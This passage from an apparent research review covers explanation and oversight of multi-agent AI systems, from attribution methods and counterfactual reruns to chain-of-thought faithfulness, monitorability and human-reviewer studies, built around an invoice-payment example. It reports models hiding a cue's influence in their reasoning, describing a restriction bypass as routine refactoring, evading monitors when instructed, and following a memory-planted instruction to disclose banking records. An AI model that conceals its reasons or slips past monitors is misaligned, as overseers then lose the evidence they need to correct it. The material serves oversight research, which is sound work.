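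The case for experimenting with feature attribution and counterfactual explanation is mainly practical. Both methods already exist, and both have versions that need only a model's inputs and outputs. But the review contains no experiments, and it lists serious limits. LIME misses dependencies between agents, and SHAP scores are hard to combine when agents have different contexts. For example, the Checker's approval might score 0.8 for the Payer's decision, and the Searcher's message might score 0.55 for the Checker's. Their product, 0.44, would have no clear meaning as the Searcher's score for the Payer's decision, because each score is an average over a different set of inputs to a different model.

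The missing date is a more basic problem, because neither method scores information that was not in the Checker's input. The scores could correctly show that the Searcher's message was influential without indicating that anything was missing from it.

### Job adverts and airline bookings

*From Features to Actions* compares attribution with trace-based checks, starting with a conventional task, deciding whether a job advert was for an IT job. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues altered the inputs slightly and measured how well the ranking of the most important words held up. For a simple model based on word frequencies, the Spearman correlation between rankings was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. For a small neural network it was only 0.61, which the abstract doesn't mention. Stability doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since a method can give the same wrong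 ranking every time.

The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and 33 web-research tasks from AssistantBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each trace and checked it against a rubric of six possible faults, without access to the outcome or the correct answer. These are the shares of airline runs in which it found each fault:

| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
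| Actions did not fit the user's intent | 63.2% | 41.9% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| Inconsistent tracking of the state of the task | 52.6% | 19.4% |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% |

A state-tracking fault occurs when an agent's understanding of the task no longer matches the real situation, for example because it relies on a condition that has since changed. Such faults were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with a state-tracking fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

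The percentages correspond to only 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although elsewhere the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes. By Fisher's exact test on the first set of counts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence if the fault had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker here because the rubric has six faults. The pattern also did not appear on AssistantBench, where the judge found state-tracking faults in 45% of failed runs and in one of the two successful ones, though two successes are too few to say much either way.

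### Whether the comparison was fair

Chaduvula and colleagues favour trace-based checks for diagnosing failures, but they did not apply SHAP to the runs themselves. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each fault in the rubric, and trained a simple statistical model to predict success from them. They then applied SHAP to that model, and it ranked intent first, with state tracking and tool use close behind.

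No method could find the faulty step from six values that contain no information about steps, so SHAP's failure to find it is almost no evidence of how well SHAP would work on the messages and tool results in a run. The values also came from GPT-5's judgements, so any mistakes in those judgements carried over into SHAP's results.

The paper cannot report how often GPT-5's checks located the true faults correctly, because nobody had marked where those faults were. It doesn't report any comparison with human judges either. GPT-5 found poor recovery from errors in about two thirds of successful runs, so many of its findings did not explain a failure.

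The association between state-tracking faults and failure also does not show that the faults caused the failures. A difficult task with many steps could make an agent lose track and also fail for other reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational and may not apply to several agents working together. To test for causation, researchers could correct the agent's understanding of the task's state midway through each run and count how many runs then succeed.

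The rubric could still help decide which runs people review first. A company with 1,000 runs a day could start with those that have a state-tracking fault. The paper also suggests keeping each explanation with its evidence and the results of any checks, such as a replay. A reviewer could then see whether a statement about the Checker is based on an entry in the trace or only on the judge's opinion.

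### Ranking the parts of a run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, apply attribution to an agent's run. They divide each run into components, such as a user's instruction, an entry in the agent's memory, or a tool call with its result. The task is to rank the components that precede a given behaviour by how much they contributed to it. Their benchmark has 1,351 runs. The behaviour to explain is an ordinary action that serves the agent's task in 409 runs, an unsafe action in 532, and a refusal to do something unsafe in 410. In one of the unsafe runs, an instruction stored in memory later made the agent disclose banking records.

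They tested two simple methods. The incremental method, based on *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), reveals the run one component at a time and measures how much each one raises the model's probability of producing the behaviour. Leave-one-out gives the model everything except one component and measures how much the probability falls:

$$s_i=\ell(y\mid\text{all components})-\ell(y\mid\text{all components except } i)$$

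Here $y$ is the behaviour and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled main cause first.

| Behaviour | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

In 511 of the 1,349 scored runs, the main cause came immediately before the behaviour. A rule that always named the last component before the behaviour would be right 37.9% of the time, slightly more often than the incremental method. Leave-one-out does better, but mostly on these easy cases. By the paper's figures, it was right in about 92% of them and in only 30% of the runs where something came between the cause and the behaviour. The invoice run belongs to the harder group, since the Checker's approval comes between the Searcher's result and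 the payment.

Repetition may be part of the reason, because leave-one-out has the same weakness as removing one agent at a time. If the number 4417 appears in both the Searcher's result and the Checker's approval, removing either one leaves the number in the other, so both could score close to zero.

For unsafe actions, the benchmark also labels the intermediate components that spread an attacker's influence through the run and those that carry out the harmful action. Leave-one-out ranked 64–90% of the components that carried out the action in its top three, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21–29% of those that spread the influence. An investigator who used leave-one-out after an attack would probably learn how the agent carried out the harmful action before learning how the attacker had persuaded it.

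The labels should be treated with some caution. Chen and colleagues list human review among their contributions, but they describe only automatic format checks and review by a language model when explaining how they validated the labels. A language model also repairs rejected labels. They concede that some runs allow other plausible explanations. They did not rerun the agents without the supposed main cause, so the benchmark measures agreement with a considered opinion about causes. They also leave collaboration between agents to future work.

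### Changing an action and running the system again

A probability score measures how likely one agent was to act as it did, given its input. An overseer usually wants to know what would have happened to the payment, which depends on how the other agents, the database and the bank would have responded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on agents that manage communication networks, argues that questions about the environment's response require a simulation.

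Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculated a Shapley value for every action of every agent in simulations of sudden inflation, market crashes and polarisation on a social network. To remove an action, they replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe and ran the simulation again. With four agents and five time steps, there are 20 actions. Estimates from 1,000 samples per action nearly matched the exact values, with a similarity typically above 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). That still takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, which is practical in a small simulation but much less so for agents that call large models and outside services.

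In the economy, most of the risk built up within the first fifth to half of the run, depending on the model. In the social network, it built up almost entirely at the end. A few agents usually contributed most of the risk. An overseer could not have seen it building up at the time, because the calculation starts from the event and works backwards.

When they rerun the simulation, the actions they do not replace must happen exactly as before, even if the situation has changed. In the invoice run, replacing the Searcher's result with the current account would make no difference, because the Payer would still pay account 4417. Only replacing the Payer's own action would prevent the loss, so the Payer would get a share of 1 and the others 0. If the later agents could react to the Searcher's corrected result, the Checker would approve the current account and the Payer would pay it.

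*MACIE* (2025) lets the other agents react, but it predicts their reactions with a causal model learned from data. If those data include no case in which the Checker received a date, the model can only extrapolate. C3, described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), keeps the history up to one agent's decision fixed, samples other messages the agent could have sent, and measures the outcome of each. Applied to the Searcher, this would show whether a message with the date would usually have led to a different payment.

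### Questioning a simulator

An investigator still has to decide which changes to try. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) give that choice to a language model in AXIS, the method they present in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. They tested AXIS on simulated traffic, where a user might ask why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane.

1. The language model receives the question and a description in words of what the vehicles did.
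2. It sends a query to the simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently from a given moment, or ask what a vehicle was doing at some point.
3. The simulator runs the changed situation, with the other vehicles free to react, and returns the result.
4. The language model writes a provisional explanation. It then asks another question or stops, after at most ten rounds.
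5. It writes a final explanation from everything it has collected.

For the lane change, one model's experiments showed that vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when vehicle 1 did not merge or was absent. The model's explanation was that vehicle 0 had moved to avoid vehicle 1. Unlike an attribution score, this explanation comes with experiments that a reader can repeat.

Gyevnár and colleagues used ten traffic situations with up to five vehicles, and asked up to three questions about each situation. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the explanations' correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing them with an expert's account, and then used them to choose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. The table compares explanations written without the simulator with those written with AXIS.

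| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53%. Explanations written without the simulator therefore gave it little or no help, even though they may have sounded convincing. AXIS improved goal predictions for four of the five models, but next-action predictions got worse for three. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's rise from 59% to 73% would be three more correct answers.

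Another reason the correctness scores favour AXIS is that it had several attempts, while the comparison explanation had only one. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the paper reports the round with the best combination of correctness and preference scores. A user without the expert's answer could not choose the best round this way, and the rounds varied. In the seventh, for example, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and to base its whole explanation on that result.

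No people took part in the evaluation. Claude gave lower preference scores to AXIS for three models, often because an explanation lacked exact times or distances, which human readers might not need. Predicting behaviour is a better test than preference, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) develops that test further. If somebody is right that misleading parameter names caused a model's coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An overseer can test an explanation of the Checker's approval in the same way, without first establishing the true cause of the approval.

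AXIS can work with any simulator in which the user can override an agent's actions and continue from a chosen moment. This requirement is easier to meet for simulated driving than for the invoice system. The company would need a test copy of its payment system, the same versions of the models, and the supplier database as it was on the day of the payment. If it used today's database, in which somebody has since corrected the account, the rerun would pay the right account without any change to the agents. AXIS might then report that the loss was a chance error by the Searcher, which would be wrong even though it agreed with every simulation. It is also unclear how well the method works with many more than five agents, as Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge.

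Rerunning a payment after the loss helps with accountability, but a company can also test the same changes before the system goes into service. It could give the Checker 100 test invoices with old accounts, once with the date of the record and once without, and count the approvals. If the Checker approves nearly all of them without the date and few with it, the company should make the date a required field. If it approves them either way, a required field won't help until the company also instructs the Checker to reject old records.

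## Experiments on whether agents' stated reasons are true

The log of the invoice run records "Matches the search result" as the reason for the Checker's approval. Accepting this reason is easier than rerunning the Checker with changed inputs, which takes time and a test copy of the system. Researchers have measured how often such reasons match what drove a model's answer. Their results range from a quarter of cases to about nine in ten, depending on the model, the test and who counts the matches.

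### When an agent gives a reason

An agent writes its chain of thought before it answers or acts, so the text can affect what it does. If somebody asks for an explanation afterwards, the answer already exists, and the model only has to produce text that fits it. A message to another agent is meant to get the next step done and may contain no reason.

The Checker's chain of thought might read: "The number is the same as in the search result. There is no date, but the instructions don't ask for one." If asked the next day, the Checker might say that it had verified the account against the supplier's file. The Payer received only the word "Approved".

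A stated reason is faithful if it matches what caused the behaviour, whether or not it is a good reason. For example, "matches the search result" is faithful if the match led to the approval, even though the account was wrong.

### Planting a cue

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so experimenters create one by adding a cue to the prompt. They see whether the cue changes the answer and count how often the model's reasoning cites it as a reason. In an example with invented numbers, the company has 200 test accounts that the Checker ought to refuse.

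1. It runs the Checker on all of them without a cue. The Checker refuses 180.
2. It runs those 180 again with one added sentence, which says that the finance director has already approved the account. The Checker now approves 60.
3. It reads the chains of thought from those 60 runs. In 24 of them, the text gives the director's approval as a reason. The other 36 give a different reason, such as a matching number.

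$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning admits the cue}}{\text{all changed answers}}=\frac{24}{60}=40\%$$

The 120 runs in which the Checker still refused do not count, because the cue did not change its decision. Chance can still distort the result. Suppose the company repeats the 180 runs without the cue and the Checker approves 10 accounts anyway. Then about 10 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the director, and the better estimate is 24 out of 50, or 48%.

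In an early experiment of this kind, Chen, Benton and colleagues put six kinds of cue into multiple-choice questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the answers the cue had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed chain of thought can still be incomplete.

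### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Young asked each of 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong option. The five cues that added text changed 10,276 answers to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged that the reasoning depended on the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

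Young also used a second counting method, in which software searched each text for telltale words such as "professor" and three other language models judged only the texts without them. This raised the overall figure to 82.6%, but the effect varied a lot between cues.

| Cue | Sonnet's judgement | Word search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
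| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search counts any mention of the cue, whereas Sonnet judged whether the reasoning relied on it. Many texts presumably mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. An overseer who searches a log for keywords could therefore conclude that models nearly always admit the cue's influence, when a stricter reader would find an admission in about half the cases.

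DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Sonnet as the judge, almost twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader criterion. A company therefore should not compare percentages from different studies as if they measured the same thing.

Random answer changes may also have lowered some of Young's faithfulness figures, because each question was run only once without a cue. The sixth cue only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and about 3% of answers changed to it. If random changes were that common with the other cues, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 changes for "You chose this answer before", and the true faithfulness for that cue could be closer to 50%.

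Faithfulness also doesn't measure how often a cue changes the answer. Qwen3.5-27B changed its answer in 44.6% of runs with a cue, and Seed-1.6-Flash in 22.4%. Multiplying each rate by the share of changed answers without an admission gives roughly 14% of runs for both models. An overseer would therefore face about as many silently influenced answers from either model, even though Qwen scores much better on faithfulness.

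### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Cue tests only work when the cue misleads the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that as models improve, cues mislead them less often, leaving fewer cases to count. They instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and others call this simulatability.

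In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then has to guess what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

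If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations improved the guesses, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the second model read the chain of thought instead of the explanation for users.

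The gains varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. In 5–15% of cases, all five guessing models were wrong despite having the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it steered the car into the men, the opposite of what a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted.

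These are averages for classification tasks in which a model has no obvious incentive to misreport its reasons. They support using explanations to predict how the Checker will treat the next invoice, but not to rule out a particular mistake by the Checker.

### Reasons reconstructed from inputs and outputs

When the log contains no reasoning, a tool such as Watson has to infer it from inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues count reasoning as logged only if the agent explicitly exposed it, so these inputs and outputs do not count.

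The Checker's input and output are consistent with at least three reasons for its approval. It may have compared the account numbers, recognised the supplier's name, or approved whatever it received. Software can pick the most plausible reason and may often be right, but nothing in the record of that run distinguishes them. To distinguish them, the company could run another experiment in which it sends the Checker an account that does not match the search result. If the Checker still approves it, the match was probably not the reason.

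Mayne and colleagues give some evidence on how useful a reconstructed reason can be. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had reached the same answer.

| Family of the model | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
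| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation was consistently better than an outsider's for predicting its behaviour, which suggests that the model has some access to its own workings. But the outsider's explanation gave about nine tenths of the improvement in prediction that the model's own did. Reconstructed reasons can therefore be quite good for predicting behaviour. The result also means that a competent outsider with only the question and the answer can provide most of the predictive value of a model's own explanation.

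A logged chain of thought records only what the model wrote. *From Features to Actions* recommends linking each stated intention to the action and tool result that followed, and flagging any difference between them. If the Checker writes that it confirmed the date but its input contains no date, software can detect the contradiction. Software cannot detect a false reason that is consistent with the log, for example if the Checker cites a matching account number that played no part in the approval.

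### Why reasoning text might be worth reading

A language model produces one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that text in later steps. The chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation, and a task with many dependent steps may be impossible without it. If so, a model that plans something complicated has to write down at least some of the plan. An explanation written afterwards is not part of that computation, so the model can leave the plan out of it.

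How much protection this gives depends on what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) measured this on more than 30,000 questions. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person a little over 3 minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year, and the paper's median forecast for it was more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

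That forecast may already be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the newer model's limit is about ten times higher. That would raise a 3-minute limit to about half an hour, though the two sets of tests may not be comparable. The Checker didn't need such ability to make its mistake, because comparing two account numbers takes a person a few seconds. The argument from hard tasks therefore gives an overseer no reason to expect the cause of such an approval to appear in the text.

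### How reasoning text can mislead

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three kinds of unfaithful reasoning, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first, and the text justifies it | Plant a cue and see whether the text admits it |
| The model needs to write the text, but the words do not reflect the computation | Alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected |
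| The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance falls |

A model could pass the cue test and fail either of the others. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests, although Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measurements of faithfulness.

Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the company penalises the Checker during training whenever its reasoning contains the words "I did not check the date". The Checker can avoid the penalty by checking the date or by leaving out the sentence. Leaving it out may be easier to learn, and would remove the overseer's evidence without preventing any wrong payments. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought can have this effect.

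Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep a model's stated reasoning accurate. Rewarding only correct answers puts no direct pressure on the text, but it also doesn't reward accurate descriptions of the model's methods. According to Young's summary, when training by Chen, Benton and colleagues led models to exploit cues for reward, the models' reasoning mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points while accuracy held steady.

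By contrast, Mayne and colleagues followed one open model, Olmo 3, through its training and found that its explanations may have become more faithful. The studies used different measures and rewards, so they don't yet establish that training on outcomes generally makes reasoning less faithful. A company that retrains an agent should repeat the tests afterwards.

### What OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra

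A chain of thought can be useful to an overseer without being perfectly faithful. Monitorability is the degree to which a chain of thought lets an observer predict or detect behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

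In the tests behind this statement, Astra carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. A monitor scores higher for detecting the behaviour when it is present and for not reporting it when it is absent, so a monitor that always raises an alarm scores badly.

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
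|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
| Actions and outputs | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. Astra's wording also contributed slightly. In some coding tasks with short chains of thought, Astra described a way around a restriction as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. In two kinds of task, Astra remained less monitorable even when its chains of thought were longer. One was a set of health questions in which a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion.

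Even so, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better in these tests than monitors limited to actions. Actions may be enough to identify a deleted database, but they are less useful for telling an honest mistake from deliberately poor work.

OpenAI also tested how well models can control their chain of thought by giving them harmless instructions about it, such as to use only lowercase letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can control its chain of thought does not necessarily misuse that ability, but its chain of thought is weaker evidence. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though it did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required.

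The *Safety overview* notes that the findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the decline in the table occurred without any such instruction, and even if a model commits fewer violations, an overseer with less evidence may find them harder to catch.

The cause of the change is unclear. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning (training through rewards), but OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward depended directly on the chain of thought's text. OpenAI also doubts that the model's architecture explains the change. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were nevertheless alarmed by the use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. They feared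 that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind calls monitoring Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. Each company mostly relies on its own tests, so readers cannot tell from these statements which model is easiest to monitor.

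### When one agent's reason is another agent's input

In a multi-agent system, the next agent usually receives an answer without the chain of thought behind it. Young used a simple word search to look for mentions of the cue in both, and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, which left little room for reasons. Either way, if the director's supposed approval swayed the Checker, the Payer would probably receive "Approved" with no mention of the director.

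The chain of thought does not always reveal more than the final answer. In the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. If a log keeps both the reasoning and the final answer, an overseer can check each for the opinion's influence.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment comes close to a test between agents, since one model reads another's explanation and predicts its behaviour. But the models do not work on a joint task, and a bad prediction has no consequences. OpenAI's monitors also read another model's reasoning, but they oversee that model rather than work with it. Two other papers address parts of the problem. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies how chains of thought transfer between models, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How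 Preference Cues* (2026) varies where a cue appears. This matters because an agent may encounter a misleading cue in another agent's message or a tool's result instead of in its instructions.

A company could test the handoff from the Checker to the Payer. It would add the director's approval to the Checker's input, select the runs in which this changed the Checker's answer, and send the Payer three versions of the Checker's message: its approval alone, its approval with its stated reason, and its approval with the real reason, that the director had approved. If the Payer pays in the first two cases and usually refuses in the third, omitting the real reason affects the payment as well as the later investigation.

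Reasons that agents write for each other may also be hard for people to read. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misaligned agents. The report printed sub-agents' chains of thought beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. These interpretations are also inferences, so an auditor needs the original text to check them.

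## Experiments with human overseers

A ranking of suspected faults or a plain-language interpretation of a log helps oversight only if the people who read it notice more mistakes or intervene better. Researchers have tested this in small experiments, mostly with six to twelve people. Participants usually liked the new tools, and some worked faster or reported more faults. There is much less evidence that they judged the agents' work more accurately.

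### Three tools for finding faults

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a multi-agent run in three layers: the plans and whether each action in them succeeded, the agents' steps for each action, and the original log. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets a developer go back to an earlier message, change it and continue the run from there. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) turns the log into a flowchart and uses a language model to judge the output of each task.

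| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Measured performance | Participants' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | 12 | Log in order of time | 3.67 failures reported, against 2.25 | Confidence of 4.50 out of 5, against 3.42 |
| AGDebugger, finding errors | 6 | Version without resets or an overview | Equally good descriptions of errors | 5 of 6 preferred the full tool |
| AGDebugger, steering agents | 8 | None | 2 of 8 reached the right answer | Resets rated 4.9 out of 5 |
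| XAGEN | 8 | Raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool | None | Higher ratings on all four questions |

DiLLS has the best evidence of the three. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one failed run of Magentic-One with DiLLS and 20 minutes on another with the plain log. The 63% increase in reported failures is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.05). But Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so some of the reports may have been wrong. They asked participants for evidence and compared the reports of the three people who examined each run. All three named 58% of the reported failures with DiLLS and 20% with the plain log. The higher agreement is encouraging, but DiLLS marks failed actions with a symbol, which could have led everyone to the same places whether or not the real fault was there.

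In the first AGDebugger experiment, participants had 15 minutes per run and the correct answer to the task. The two logs had 71 and 90 messages. Participants read for about ten minutes before they changed anything, which left little time for changing messages to make a difference.

In the steering experiment, Epperson and colleagues gave eight other people a list of the errors that the first group had found, and half an hour to get the agents to the right answer. The two who succeeded had both changed a message near the beginning of the run. Nobody attempted the task without the tool, so the experiment cannot show how much AGDebugger helped. Several participants could not tell whether a change had worked, because a language model may answer differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. They still rated the reset feature close to the maximum, and some said they had learned from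 it how the agents behaved. That may be useful, but it is different from intervening successfully. A reset also cannot undo actions outside the system, such as a sent email or, in the invoice run, a bank transfer.

The XAGEN results are all participants' opinions. Eight colleagues of the researchers tried to improve two badly configured workflows, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Wang, Koh and colleagues leave objective measures, such as the time people take to find an error, to future work. They also had not tested the accuracy of the language-model judge. One participant found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own", and some copied its reasons straight into their new instructions for the agents, so they would have copied any mistakes in those reasons too.

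Participants in all of these experiments were told to look for faults or to improve poor results, but someone reviewing an invoice payment usually has to decide first whether anything is wrong.

### Deciding whether anything is wrong

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in three experiments, each with 12 people. The experiments used Magentic-UI, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows users its plan, actions and screenshots.

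In the first experiment, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer. In another task, the log recorded that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant read the entry and believed it, but the cart held only two.

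The second experiment compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Summary | Right decisions on wrong answers | Right decisions on correct answers | Average time |
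|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart emphasised the process most and was the least effective at exposing wrong answers. However, each summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People also took over two minutes longer per task with the checklist.

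For the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, corrected for small samples.

| Outcome with the new interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 0.18 |
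| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

Participants found errors faster, but their final decisions were hardly more accurate. With only 12 participants, the results are consistent with either a moderate improvement in accuracy or none. The effect on confidence is the most worrying result, because a reviewer who is confident that the agent is right has no reason to ask a colleague or open the original log.

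### Over-reliance

Explanations can increase over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but explaining the advice did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

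An invented example shows how this can leave accuracy unchanged. A reviewer sees 100 payments, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 60 correct payments and rejects 10 wrong ones, making 70 right decisions. With explanations, the reviewer accepts four more correct payments and four more wrong ones, so the number of right decisions stays at 70. The company would still be worse off, because four more payments go to the wrong account and the only benefit is four fewer needless delays.

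Bansal and colleagues studied single recommendations, whereas an agent produces a long series of actions. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the orderly series of actions seems to have worked like a persuasive explanation. Some participants also trusted a wrong answer because it came with evidence, without having looked at every screenshot. The invoice run is persuasive in the same way, because a search, a check and a payment are the steps a careful clerk would take, and a flowchart of them would look reasonable.

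### Approving actions one at a time

Many systems ask a person to approve certain actions. Magentic-UI does this for irreversible actions, which in the invoice run would be the transfer. The request might read: "Pay \$1,840 to account ending 4417. Approved by Checker." A reviewer who sees only this has no reason to refuse. Also asking for approval of the database query and the Checker's decision would not help much, since each looks fine on its own. The transfer request has to include the year 2021.

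Participants in the first Magentic-UI experiment also wanted a third choice besides accepting and rejecting. For the invoice, this could mean sending the task back with an instruction to find a more recent account.

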